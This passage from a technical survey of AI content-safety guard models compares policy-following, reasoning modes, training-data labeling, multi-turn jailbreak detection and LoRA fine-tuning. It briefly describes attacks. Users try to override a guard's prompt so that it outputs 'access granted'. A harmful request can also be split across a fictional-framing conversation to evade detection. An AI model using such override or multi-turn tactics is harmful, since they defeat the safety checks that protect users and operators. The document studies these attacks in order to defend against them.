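Llama Guard falls between these two designs. It was trained on one set of six categories, but the list sits in the prompt, and the list varied during training so that the model would have to use it. To test whether the model could apply a list it had never trained on, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's list with the OpenAI Moderation dataset and measured AUPRC for classifying text as safe or unsafe.

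| Setup | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.856 |

Llama Guard's prompt included two to four example texts per category, some unsafe and some safe but borderline. The model's weights stayed the same. With these examples, Llama Guard beat OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's own data.

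Most of that score did not come from the new policy, though. Llama Guard already scored 0.837 under Meta's rules, presumably because Meta and OpenAI forbid mostly the same things. Naming OpenAI's categories added 0.010, which could easily be noise on 1,680 texts. Adding examples raised the score by another 0.025, so giving the guard examples seems to help more than naming the categories.

Scores for single categories were lower. This measure penalizes the guard for flagging an unsafe text under the wrong category, and Llama Guard's own rules do not separate hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. Examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps but did not close them. The guard was good at detecting unsafe text in general but much less accurate at applying one particular rule.

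### Shieldstral and the yes-or-no question

Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, handles one particular rule at a time. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn every moderation task into a yes-or-no question. The input has three fields. The instruction gives the setting and how strict to be, the query asks the question, and the document holds the content to judge, which can be a prompt, a reply, both together or an image. The phishing request might go in like this:

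| Field | Security research tool | Mental-health service |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Flag only clear violations | Flag borderline cases too |
| Query | Does this message ask for help attacking a named person or company? | Does this message ask for content meant to frighten or deceive someone? |
| Document | The phishing request | The phishing request |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The model reads the three fields in one pass. Its score is the probability of "yes" rather than "no", calculated as for Llama Guard's verdict words, and the default threshold is 0.5. Each additional rule takes another pass. Because the query comes before the document, the software can't reuse the model's computation on the document when the query changes.

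A model could do well on ordinary safety data while making little use of the query, since the correct answer to most safety questions about most unsafe texts is "yes". Most of Mistral's training data comes from public datasets converted to this format, but it also includes about 4.4 million generated examples designed to prevent this shortcut. To create them, a large language model receives a harmless text, a target category and a sibling, which is a similar category from the same part of the taxonomy. It rewrites the text to violate the target but not the sibling, and writes a question about each category. In one pair, the text praises a plan to burn a place down while the people inside are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" to the question about encouraging physical violence and "no" to the question about the sibling category.

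Both halves of the pair use the same document, so the answers differ only because of the query. A guard that answered "yes" to anything unsafe would get only one of the two answers right. The altered category lists in Llama Guard's training served the same purpose, but Shieldstral's version is harder because the query names a category similar to the one the document actually violates. The training also covers broader rules by treating a text that violates a narrow category as violating every wider category above it.

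For its adaptability test, Mistral kept the question put to the guard the same and changed the text. One text began as a harmless query about whether people can control gravity with their minds. A language model rewrote it once to describe physical harm and once to describe a kidnapping. When asked whether the text describes deliberate physical harm, the guard should answer "yes" for the physical harm version and "no" for the kidnapping version, although both are unsafe.

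Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3 on this test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which has almost seven times as many parameters and reasons before it answers, scored 94.1. Mistral designed the test and generated its items much as it generated the training pairs, but with different language models and a separately designed taxonomy of 52 narrow categories. Practice on near misses must still have given Shieldstral some advantage over guards that had none, which makes gpt-oss-safeguard's lead more impressive.

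On a validation set of the same kind, the reported accuracy figures imply that roughly 63% of the items deserve a "yes", so a guard that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77. A version of Shieldstral trained only on public data scored below that baseline, at 61.1. Its flags were right 90.8% of the time, but it missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated pairs raised F1 to 84.4, and the final model, a blend of several checkpoints, reached 88.7.

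The test mostly doesn't show how well the guard handles exceptions. Its questions concern kinds of harm, such as physical violence as opposed to kidnapping, whereas the security company's policy forbids something and then permits a version of it. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, calls it an open question how faithfully any such model follows the supplied policy rather than what it learned in training. In trials by ROOST, a nonprofit that publishes free moderation tools, Shieldstral did better with detailed, explicit policies than with terse ones. Mistral AI allows for this by letting operators define unsafe content in the instruction field.

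### Reasoning before the verdict

A rule with exceptions takes several steps to apply, and some guards write those steps out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, takes a policy and a piece of content, writes its reasoning and then gives a conclusion. It is the public version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

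OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that puts several policies in the prompt at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right on every policy. The 20b model got 43.6% and the 120b model 46.3%, while the chat models they came from got about 32%. These scores look poor partly because the scoring is strict. If a guard judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

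The gains were smaller on ordinary tests. The 20b model had an F1 of 82.9 on the OpenAI Moderation set and 79.9 on ToxicChat, both about four points above its parent model. The 120b model did no better. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends training one for more complex risks.

Small guards can reason too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a guard built on a Gemma chat model with 4 billion parameters. Its developers kept the delay down by training it on one-sentence explanations. In one of their examples, the policy for a technical support chatbot forbids investment advice. When a user who has been getting help with a printer asks which stocks to buy, the guard labels the message harmful, though many fixed harm taxonomies would allow it.

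An operator can turn the reasoning on or off without changing the weights. On standard safety tests, the average F1 was 84.8 with reasoning off and 84.2 with it on. On custom policies, it was 85.7 with reasoning off and 86.8 with it on.

These averages hide big differences between policies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives separate scores for a newer guard with the same backbone:

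| Custom policy | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game development | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Arabic language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film production | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Reasoning raised the score by 11 points for the game developer and lowered it by 13 for the film producer. The average across all nine policies changed by less than half a point. Some of these swings may be noise from small test sets, and it's hard to see why reasoning would help with a game studio's rules but hurt with a film studio's. An operator would have to test its own policy with and without reasoning.

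However, reasoning may make a guard easier to train. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reports that reasoning guards need far fewer training examples than other guards to reach competitive scores. Performance rose quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples and leveled off beyond about 5,000.

### AdaGuard and learning when to reason

If reasoning helps only some of the time, a guard could reason only in those cases. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American bank Capital One, describes a guard trained to do this. AdaGuard receives a message with a list of policies and returns a verdict on each. In its three modes, it reasons about every policy, about none, or only about those it classifies as hard.

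Its training has two stages. In the supervised stage, each example appears three times, once for each mode. In the automatic version, the correct answer includes reasoning only for hard policies. The researchers estimated difficulty from how often three other models agreed on the verdict. This stage improved accuracy but didn't teach the model when to reason. In automatic mode, it then used reasoning for only 0.4% of the test policies.

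The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same input, the training software scores them, and the higher-scoring answers become more likely. When the model reasons about a policy, the software also has it give a verdict on that policy without reasoning, and sets the reward by comparing the two verdicts.

| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
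|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 if the policy was hard, +0.8 if easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

A larger model grades the quality of the reasoning, and the grade scales these rewards up or down. Separate rewards cover the output format and whether the guard reasons after calling a policy hard. The comparison keeps the guard selective about when it reasons. When the researchers left it out, the guard soon reasoned about nearly everything. With both the comparison and the quality grade, it reasoned about 37% of policies and was just as accurate.

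Reasoning still introduced a surprising number of errors. Near the end of training, it corrected a wrong verdict on about 23% of the policies where the model used it, but changed a correct verdict to a wrong one on about 17%. Nearly all the benefit was on hard policies, and accuracy on easy ones was about the same with or without reasoning.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues timed several guards on the same four GPUs. The middle column of the table gives the average F1 over six tests, one of which uses policies from categories they kept out of AdaGuard's training. The last column gives the average time per message.

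| Guard | F1 on unseen policies | Average F1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, reasoning off | 86.6 | 89.3 | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 88.2 | 90.3 | 7.45 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on | 88.2 | 89.7 | 11.55 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 90.5 | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 86.6 | 90.0 | 22.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 82.0 | 62.97 |
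| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 73.7 | 74.6 | 0.83 |

Full reasoning raised AdaGuard's average F1 by 0.4 points, and by 1.6 points on unseen policies, but made it more than four times slower. Automatic mode matched full reasoning's score on unseen policies in about two thirds of the time, but was still nearly three times slower than no reasoning. The guard writes a structured answer of about 116 tokens covering every policy, so even its fastest setting takes 2.64 seconds, which is too slow for many chat products.

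Something in Capital One's setup probably caused the drop in gpt-oss-safeguard's scores at high effort, since the same model came first in Mistral's adaptability test when run at high effort. For example, the reasoning may have hit a limit on output length before the model reached a verdict.

Two other results make AdaGuard look less impressive. Gemma 4 26B, a general chat model with no guard training, matched AdaGuard's best average and scored 88.8 on the unseen policies, in 3.91 seconds. Gemma needs far more memory, which is Capital One's main argument for the smaller guard. In the table's F1 figures, a message counts as correctly flagged even if the guard names the wrong policy. Scored policy by policy, AdaGuard's automatic mode has an F1 of 80.1 on the unseen policies and 63.5 on the hard ones. The test policies came from the same synthetic process as the training data, so an operator's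 own rules could well be harder.

### Fixed categories or written policies?

These timings are mainly an argument against reasoning, although speed is the usual argument for fixed categories. Shieldstral reads a policy and answers with a single token. Reading the policy takes some computing, but software can process an unchanging policy once and reuse the result for every message, provided the policy comes first in the prompt. This reuse doesn't reduce the time a guard takes to write a thousand tokens before its verdict. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes a one-billion-parameter guard, made by the company Musubi, that offers both designs. By default it scores messages against a fixed taxonomy from NVIDIA, and in custom mode it scores them against category names and short rules that the operator types in. It generates no text in either mode.

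Consistency is a better argument for fixed rules. A fixed guard gives the same message the same score in every product until someone retrains it. With written policies, two operators who mean the same thing can phrase it differently and get different verdicts, and editing one sentence can alter decisions that nobody meant to change. ROOST's experience with terse policies suggests that this happens in practice. Operators could address this by treating a policy like software, with a version number and a set of labeled examples to rerun after each edit, but that brings back some of the labeling that a written policy was supposed to save. Still, a few hundred test examples require much less labeling than the tens of thousands that OpenAI has in mind for a strong dedicated classifier.

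Fixed categories also make audits easier to compare. An outside auditor can test a fixed guard once, and the result applies to every customer who uses it at the same threshold, whereas a policy-adaptive guard is in effect a new classifier under each policy. But the single audit measures agreement with the auditor's rules, which may differ from the customer's. Ponak warns that a guard can score well on a benchmark because its built-in judgment happens to match the benchmark's rules, then fail when an operator's rules differ from that judgment.

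In Capital One's results, WildGuard scored 77.5 on the test of unseen policies, even though it has a fixed taxonomy and was not trained to follow a supplied policy. Those policies came from the categories of public safety datasets, so a guard that detects harm in general can score well without following the policy it is given. A more convincing test would put the same message, such as the phishing request, under two policies that call for opposite verdicts, and give credit only when the guard gets both right.

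Guards that reason give auditors a written explanation of each decision, which helps them find badly worded rules. The explanation is less reliable as a record of why the guard made the decision, since OpenAI cautions that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy it was given.

The best argument for written policies is that rules change. OpenAI can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often begins with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Defenders of fixed categories can answer that retraining now takes little data. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, or about 1,000 messages, and it did roughly as well as a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it. But someone still has to find and label those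 messages, which is difficult when the harm is new.

A policy in the prompt also sits next to text written by the people the guard is checking, and some of them will try to override it. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard-20b say "access granted" against its instructions. The model passed 51.2% of these tests, compared with 63.9% for the chat model it was built from. OpenAI ran the tests in a chat setting, which is not how it recommends using the model, so the results may not apply to moderation. A user can't make a guard with a classification head write other text, but an attacker may still find wording that lowers its score.

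### Small guards first, larger ones when needed

Many operators can use more than one guard. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces a practical guide that ROOST and Musubi published in October 2026. The guide explains how to compare models on accuracy under the operator's own policy, cost at the operator's scale, speed, and how easily the model can be steered when the policy changes. It also covers routing, where a small model handles most content and passes some of it to a larger one, and explains when a single model is the better choice. Musubi makes one of the small models, so it has an interest in which setup operators choose, but OpenAI uses a similar one. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Even so, safety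 reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

Capital One timed Llama Guard 3 at 0.83 seconds per message and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, at low effort, at 8.1 seconds. If Llama Guard 3 checked every message and sent a tenth of them to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the average check would take about 1.6 seconds, but the messages sent on would still wait about nine. OpenAI sometimes avoids this wait by running Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on, and stepping in if it finds something unsafe.

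The second, larger guard can check only what the first, smaller guard flags. If the first guard catches 95% of violations and the second confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. Operators therefore set a low threshold for the first guard and accept many false alarms, which the second guard can clear.

A low threshold doesn't help with rules outside the first guard's taxonomy. The question about stocks on the technical support line breaks the operator's policy, but a fixed guard trained on violence, weapons and self-harm would probably score it near zero and never send it on. An operator with rules like that needs a first guard that takes written rules as input. Ponak and colleagues recommend PolicyLM for live chat because its 1.7-billion-parameter version scores a message against several written categories in one pass.

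## Training data and the labels people and models give it

Any guard learns to apply its rules from labeled examples, whether those rules are fixed or written into the prompt. Its mistakes often stem from the source of those examples and from who decided which ones were unsafe.

A full training example has a user's prompt, a chatbot's reply, a safety label for each, and the categories of any harm. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught, and a model suggests ways to get explosives through the post. The annotators assigned the exchange to the categories of illegal weapons and criminal planning. Many examples have only a labeled prompt, and some that include a reply also record whether it is a refusal.

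Red-team prompts, which people write to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving, are the most common starting point. BeaverTails, Aegis and the 13,997 examples behind Llama Guard all draw on Anthropic's collections, so these datasets may contain the same prompts with different labels. Real chat logs show what users type, but most of it is harmless. Language models can generate any number of prompts for any category, but these may not resemble real ones, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge about their mostly synthetic WildGuardMix. Developers also reuse older collections of online comments labeled for toxicity or hate speech. These collections are large, but the comments have no chatbot replies and rarely make requests.

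Harmful replies are harder to get because a safety-tuned chat model usually refuses. Ghosh and colleagues used an early Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests. The Qwen team used base models, which have not been trained to refuse.

### Who decided what was unsafe

The main training sets got their labels in different ways. The Aegis row below describes the newer version, which Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Aegis2.0*.

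| Set | Size | Who or what chose the labels | What happened to disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, larger version | 333,963 labels on 99,734 pairs | Crowdworkers | Every label stays in the set |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 prompts and pairs | People for whole conversations, three models for some replies | Majority vote |
| WildGuardMix, training part | 86,759 prompts and pairs | Mostly GPT-4; OpenAI's moderation API for real chats | GPT-4's label overrode the intended one |
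| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million | Several Qwen models, checked against a small human-labeled set | Vote, then relabeling by other models |
| Shieldstral | 54.1 million | Mostly the makers of the public sets | Another model's objection removed the example |

Human labeling takes a lot of supervision. Ji and colleagues selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates, and each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The researchers still rejected every batch from the first two weeks. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%, in large part because the researchers split one broad judgment about harm into 14 yes-or-no questions, one per category. The rise shows that the annotators learned the researchers' policy, but it doesn't show whether the policy was right. Ji and colleagues didn't demand full agreement, partly because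 that might have added more of their own bias.

For Aegis 2.0, 12 annotators labeled each conversation as a whole, which saved effort. The majority verdict became the prompt's label, on the reasoning that a prompt that draws out a harmful answer is itself a risk. A question about buying a tiger therefore becomes unsafe if the chatbot suggests stealing one, though it stays safe under Llama Guard's rules. An unsafe conversation may consist of a harmful request and a polite refusal, so the reply needed its own label. When the annotators had called a conversation unsafe, three language models voted on the reply.

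Models did nearly all the labeling for the larger sets. To check GPT-4's labels, Rao and colleagues had people relabel 500 items. The human labels matched GPT-4's on 92% of the prompts and 95% of the refusal labels, but on only 82% of the labels for harmful replies. Some developers still pay people to label data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a set labeled by 20 to 30 long-term annotators, who first had to pass an exam and whose new work auditors sampled every day.

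### One opinion about dog meat

The BeaverTails guidelines list eating dog meat as a controversial topic, and they count strong subjective opinions on such topics as unsafe. If a user asks, "Should every country ban eating dog meat?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes. It's cruel, and there is no good argument for allowing it," an annotator should mark the exchange unsafe. The same prompt would be part of a safe example if the chatbot had set out both sides.

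The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has no category that clearly fits. Its political category covers only deliberate falsehoods that could deceive the public, and the answer insults nobody. The prompt should be labeled safe, and so should either answer.

BeaverTails is stricter than Qwen's policy in some cases but may be more lenient in others. In one example from its guidelines, a chatbot says that "January 6th" refers to the day in 2021 when Ukraine elected its president. Annotators are to mark this safe because the error has no bearing on safety, law or morality. Under Qwen's policy, a false account of an election might well be a violation, depending on whether a chatbot's mistake counts as deliberate. A guard trained on both sets would get contradictory labels unless the input showed which rules applied.

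Zhao and colleagues found that labels in public test sets conflict more for prompts than for replies. They suspect that some dataset makers label borderline prompts safe because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others label the same prompts unsafe to stop the risk before it reaches the chatbot. Both approaches are reasonable for a product.

### Votes, repeats and the middle category

Annotators disagree even when they follow the same guidelines. They agreed about 74% of the time on Aegis and about 82% on BeaverTails. A majority vote helps if the mistakes are random. If two annotators agree 82% of the time and every item is equally hard, each is right about 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A majority of three would then be right 97% of the time. But disagreements cluster on borderline items, and if annotators overall are evenly split on an item, a majority vote of three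 is equally likely to produce either label.

The larger BeaverTails set keeps the votes separate, so the same pair can appear three times, twice as unsafe and once as safe. If *p* is the guard's score for that pair, the average training loss is

loss = −(2/3) ln *p* − (1/3) ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* is 2/3. The guard therefore learns a score that reflects the share of annotators who objected, whereas a majority label would push the score toward 1. At a threshold of 0.5 the guard flags the pair either way, but at 0.8 it does so only if it was trained on the majority label. Repeats also cause a problem when developers split the set at random, because copies of the same pair end up in both the training and the test data.

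Some developers give doubtful items a separate category. The Aegis annotators could choose "Needs Caution" when they were unsure or lacked context, and they used it for about 13% of their labels. In the first Aegis paper, Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard on the same examples, counting "Needs Caution" as safe for the permissive version and as unsafe for the strict one.

| Test set | F1, permissive | F1, strict | AUPRC, permissive | AUPRC, strict |
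|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.847 | 0.844 |
| ToxicChat | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Aegis | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

F1 changed by up to nine points, but AUPRC hardly changed. The two guards rank texts about equally well and differ mainly in how many they flag, so an operator with access to the scores could probably have got much the same effect by adjusting one guard's threshold.

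Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label lets the operator decide whether to treat borderline content as safe or unsafe. Zhao and colleagues compared 4-billion-parameter versions with and without it. On ToxicChat, the two-label version had an F1 of 71.1, and the three-label version scored 80.9 in loose mode and 66.2 in strict mode. They didn't test the two-label version at other thresholds, and the Aegis result suggests that changing the threshold might have produced much of the gain. They also report that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, yet their instructions for the strict model call for extra safe examples, so anyone copying the recipe would need to check which direction is right.

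### Making public sets compatible

Mistral had a harder version of this problem because it wanted to combine many public datasets with different labels and categories. *Shieldstral* describes a separate hand-designed processor for each dataset that translates its labels into the guard's yes-or-no format.

A comment that an earlier project labeled as hate speech against women might become several examples, each pairing the comment with a different question. The answer is "yes" to "Is this message unsafe?" and to a question about hatred of women, but "no" to questions about hatred of a racial group or sexual content. There are always more absent categories than present ones, so the software also duplicates the "yes" examples with new wording. The number of different texts must therefore be much smaller than the 45.2 million examples from public text sets. The "no" answers are also only as reliable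 as the original labels. If the people labeling hate speech never looked for sexual content, the lack of a label for it is weak evidence that the text contains none.

Each processor also adds an instruction telling the guard how strict to be. The instruction is strict for jailbreak collections, moderate for general safety and toxicity datasets, and lenient for datasets about reply quality. Datasets with different instructions can therefore label the same text differently without contradiction. When an operator later asks the guard to be strict, it applies roughly the standard that the makers of the strict datasets used.

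The software draws the instruction, the question and the layout at random from many variants so that the guard doesn't rely on exact phrases. One example might mark the speakers with square brackets and the next with plain labels. Results in *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) suggest that guards can be very sensitive to layout, so this precaution seems sensible.

### Does a filter pass on its blind spots?

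In the last and most debatable step, an open language model classifies the examples again, and Mistral removes those where the model's label differs from the original. Public datasets contain many labeling mistakes, so some cleaning is clearly worthwhile. The objection is that this step will also remove correctly labeled examples of harms the model can't recognize.

A serious worry is that a model used to filter out labeling errors will also remove useful examples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts labeled unsafe, of which 50 are really harmless, and the filtering model judges 90% of each kind correctly. It removes 45 of the 50 errors, but also 95 of the 950 correctly labeled texts. The share of correct labels rises from 95% to 99.4%, but the filter deletes about two good examples for every bad one. The good examples it deletes are the harms that the model misses, such as threats in unfamiliar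 slang.

Mistral reports no version of Shieldstral trained without the filter, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters. Its adaptability test wouldn't reveal the problem well, because another model also checked those items and discarded the ones it disputed. On public text benchmarks, many of them with human labels, Shieldstral's average F1 of 84.9 matches that of the far larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Any damage was evidently not severe, but the model could still fail on one rare kind of harm without lowering its average much.

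There is better evidence that a labeling model's judgments carry over to the guard trained on its labels. In one experiment for Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues replaced the three models' reply labels with labels from WildGuard. The resulting guard had an F1 of 0.758 on WildGuardTest replies and 0.926 on XSTest replies, close to WildGuard's 0.754 and 0.947. Versions trained on the three models' labels scored at most 0.886 on the XSTest replies. WildGuard's developers made both reply tests, so at least part of the gain probably comes from learning their definition of harm.

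NVIDIA could not use WildGuard's labels in its released dataset because of licensing. But it chose its three models and their instructions partly by how well their labels matched WildGuard's, and WildGuard was trained largely on GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 may therefore have influenced the dataset indirectly, although it contains none of GPT-4's output.

A guard can outperform the model that labeled its training data. On WildGuardTest's jailbreak prompts, WildGuard scored 85.5 and GPT-4, its labeler, scored 81.6. One likely reason is that Rao and colleagues made their jailbreaks by disguising plain requests, so they already had a good idea which ones were harmful before any model judged the disguised versions. Text collected from the internet lacks this advantage.

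Developers can also keep the disputed examples and review them more closely. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes having a model relabel 1.9 million public examples. Examples whose new label matches the old one go straight into the training set. The rest go through repeated voting and expert checks, which takes more work than deleting them but can save correct labels.

### Safe look-alikes and refusals

A guard trained only on obvious harm and ordinary chat could do well by reacting to alarming words. The Qwen team tried to prevent shortcuts by pairing prompts such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". This pair teaches the guard that "make" is harmless, but "bomb" still perfectly predicts harm. For WildGuard, Rao and colleagues added safe prompts that contain the alarming word, modeled on XSTest's question types. That addresses the problem more directly, but it also makes XSTest a less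 independent test of WildGuard.

The standalone prompts in the training data also include 11,289 harmful and 11,411 harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, so elaborate role-play by itself is almost no help to the guard in predicting whether a prompt is harmful.

Refusals are another kind of hard safe example, because a reply like "I can't help you build a bomb" shares vocabulary with a harmful answer. For many prompts, Rao and colleagues generated both a refusal and an answer that complied. They also added cases that an early classifier got wrong, such as answers that comply but include warnings.

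In Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect of refusals by adding 5,200 of them to the training data and keeping the backbone fixed. F1 on XSTest replies rose by about 3 to 10 points, depending on how the prompt listed the categories, but F1 on Aegis 2.0's own test replies fell by one point. A developer who tested only on data from the same source would have missed the improvement.

### Long conversations and Defensive M2S

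Most of these examples have one prompt and at most one reply, but a user can spread a harmful request over many messages. In Kim's example, someone says they are writing a crime novel, then asks how the villain avoids detection, and finally asks for specific technical details, though no single message looks alarming. A guard can't learn to spot this pattern from BeaverTails, because the dataset keeps only the first question of each conversation.

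Long conversations are slow to process, so Kim tested whether a guard could learn from compressed versions of them. The method, published in January 2026, drops the chatbot's replies and puts the user's messages in a single list. Kim fine-tuned three existing 8-billion-parameter guards on 779 conversations, about half of them unsafe, and measured recall on 2,037 multi-turn jailbreaks.

| Guard | Full conversations | Hyphens | Numbers | Python code |
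|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

In the headline result, compressing the input with hyphens raised Qwen3Guard's recall from 54.9% to 93.8% and cut the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173. Numbering the same messages instead gave 33.6%. Both formats contain the same words in the same order, so the 60-point gap is better evidence of unstable training than of the value of compression. Compression lowered recall in the other eight comparisons, often drastically.

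The winning figure is also hard to interpret without a false positive rate on the same benchmark. Kim reports false positives on a separate set of 195 conversations, where Llama Guard flagged only 1 to 2% of the safe ones and caught 98% of the attacks. On the main benchmark, it caught about a quarter of the attacks or fewer. The repeat runs are also odd, because Qwen3Guard scored exactly 54.9% on full conversations in all three, and its hyphen runs used different random seeds from the rest.

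Kim's claim that compression cuts training tokens by a factor of 93 assumes that a developer would otherwise have to generate all the chatbot's replies and then train on every partial version of each conversation. If the replies already exist and the guard trains once on each full conversation, the saving is roughly a factor of nine. Compression also removes the replies, so under any layout the guard can't detect that the chatbot has started to comply.

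### What more data buys

The guards in use were trained on very different amounts of data. *TRACE* (2026) lists 514,617 examples for an NVIDIA guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard. These guards also have different backbones, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the extra examples. Measuring that effect requires changing the data while keeping the backbone the same.

Ghosh and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. With no guard training, it had an average F1 of 0.738 on two sets of prompts and two sets of replies. Training on Aegis 2.0 without the added refusals raised this to as much as 0.803. When the researchers labeled each reply with the verdict on the whole conversation, the average dropped to 0.653, so training on tens of thousands of examples with the wrong reply labels left the model worse than it was before guard training.

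Rao and colleagues removed one source at a time from WildGuard's training data. Removing the plainly worded synthetic prompts and their replies, roughly 31,500 items, lowered average F1 on public prompt tests by 2.5 points. Removing 1,888 prompts from real chats, about 2% of the data, lowered it by 2.2 points. Nearly all of the second drop came from ToxicChat, a test also built from real messages, where F1 fell by 10.3 points.

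Extra data can also lower a model's scores. Generated pairs taught Shieldstral to tell similar categories apart, but in a single model they lowered F1 on Aegis 2.0's validation data from 88.5 to 87.1. Mistral recovered most of the loss by blending that model with one trained only on public data.

Correcting training labels can improve a guard model even when the number of examples stays the same. Zhao and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to help correct Qwen3Guard's labels, and average F1 rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Some of this modest gain may reflect closer agreement with the larger model's labeling.

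None of these experiments varies only the number of training examples across the range from thousands to millions. The closest evidence is that scores for NVIDIA's reasoning guards leveled off at around 5,000 examples. An operator that can afford a few thousand labels would probably do best to label messages from its own users, including the harmless ones that its current guard flags.

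## Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

A team with labeled examples must decide how much of the backbone to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of new ones alongside some of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), and many guard developers now use it.

### A small correction to a large matrix

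Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. Inside Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta chat model, the hidden state at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. A matrix that turns this list into another of the same length has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. Full fine-tuning can change each entry independently.

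LoRA replaces W with

W + (α/r)AB

W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B. A has 4,096 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the adapter's rank and is much smaller than 4,096. Their product has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W.

A low rank limits the corrections that AB can represent. Suppose W is a 3×3 matrix and r is 1. If A is the column (1, 2, 0) and B is the row (3, 0, 1), the rows of AB are (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries, and every row is a multiple of B. At rank 32, each row of the correction is a weighted sum of the same 32 rows.

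The adapter first multiplies the input by B, which reduces 4,096 numbers to r numbers, and then uses A to expand them again. A rank-32 adapter can therefore respond to only 32 features of the input at each matrix. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that this is usually enough, because adapting a pretrained model to a new task takes only a low-rank change. Safety classification seems a good candidate, since the backbone can already read the text and only has to learn to give a verdict.

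The constant α sets the size of the correction. Elesedy and colleagues used a rank of 32 and an α of 64, so they multiplied the product AB by α/r, which is 2. Dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when a developer changes the rank. Hu and colleagues found that changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so they set α once and did not tune it.

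Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapter initially leaves the model unchanged. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the training signal for A is proportional to B and the signal for B is proportional to A. With only B at zero, the first step changes B, and later steps change both.

### 13.6 million numbers out of 8 billion

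Developers also choose which matrices get an adapter. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four matrices, called query, key, value and output. Elesedy and colleagues adapted only the query and key matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, the key matrix is smaller than the query matrix because several groups of query outputs share one group of keys.

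| | Entries in W | Entries in A and B at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
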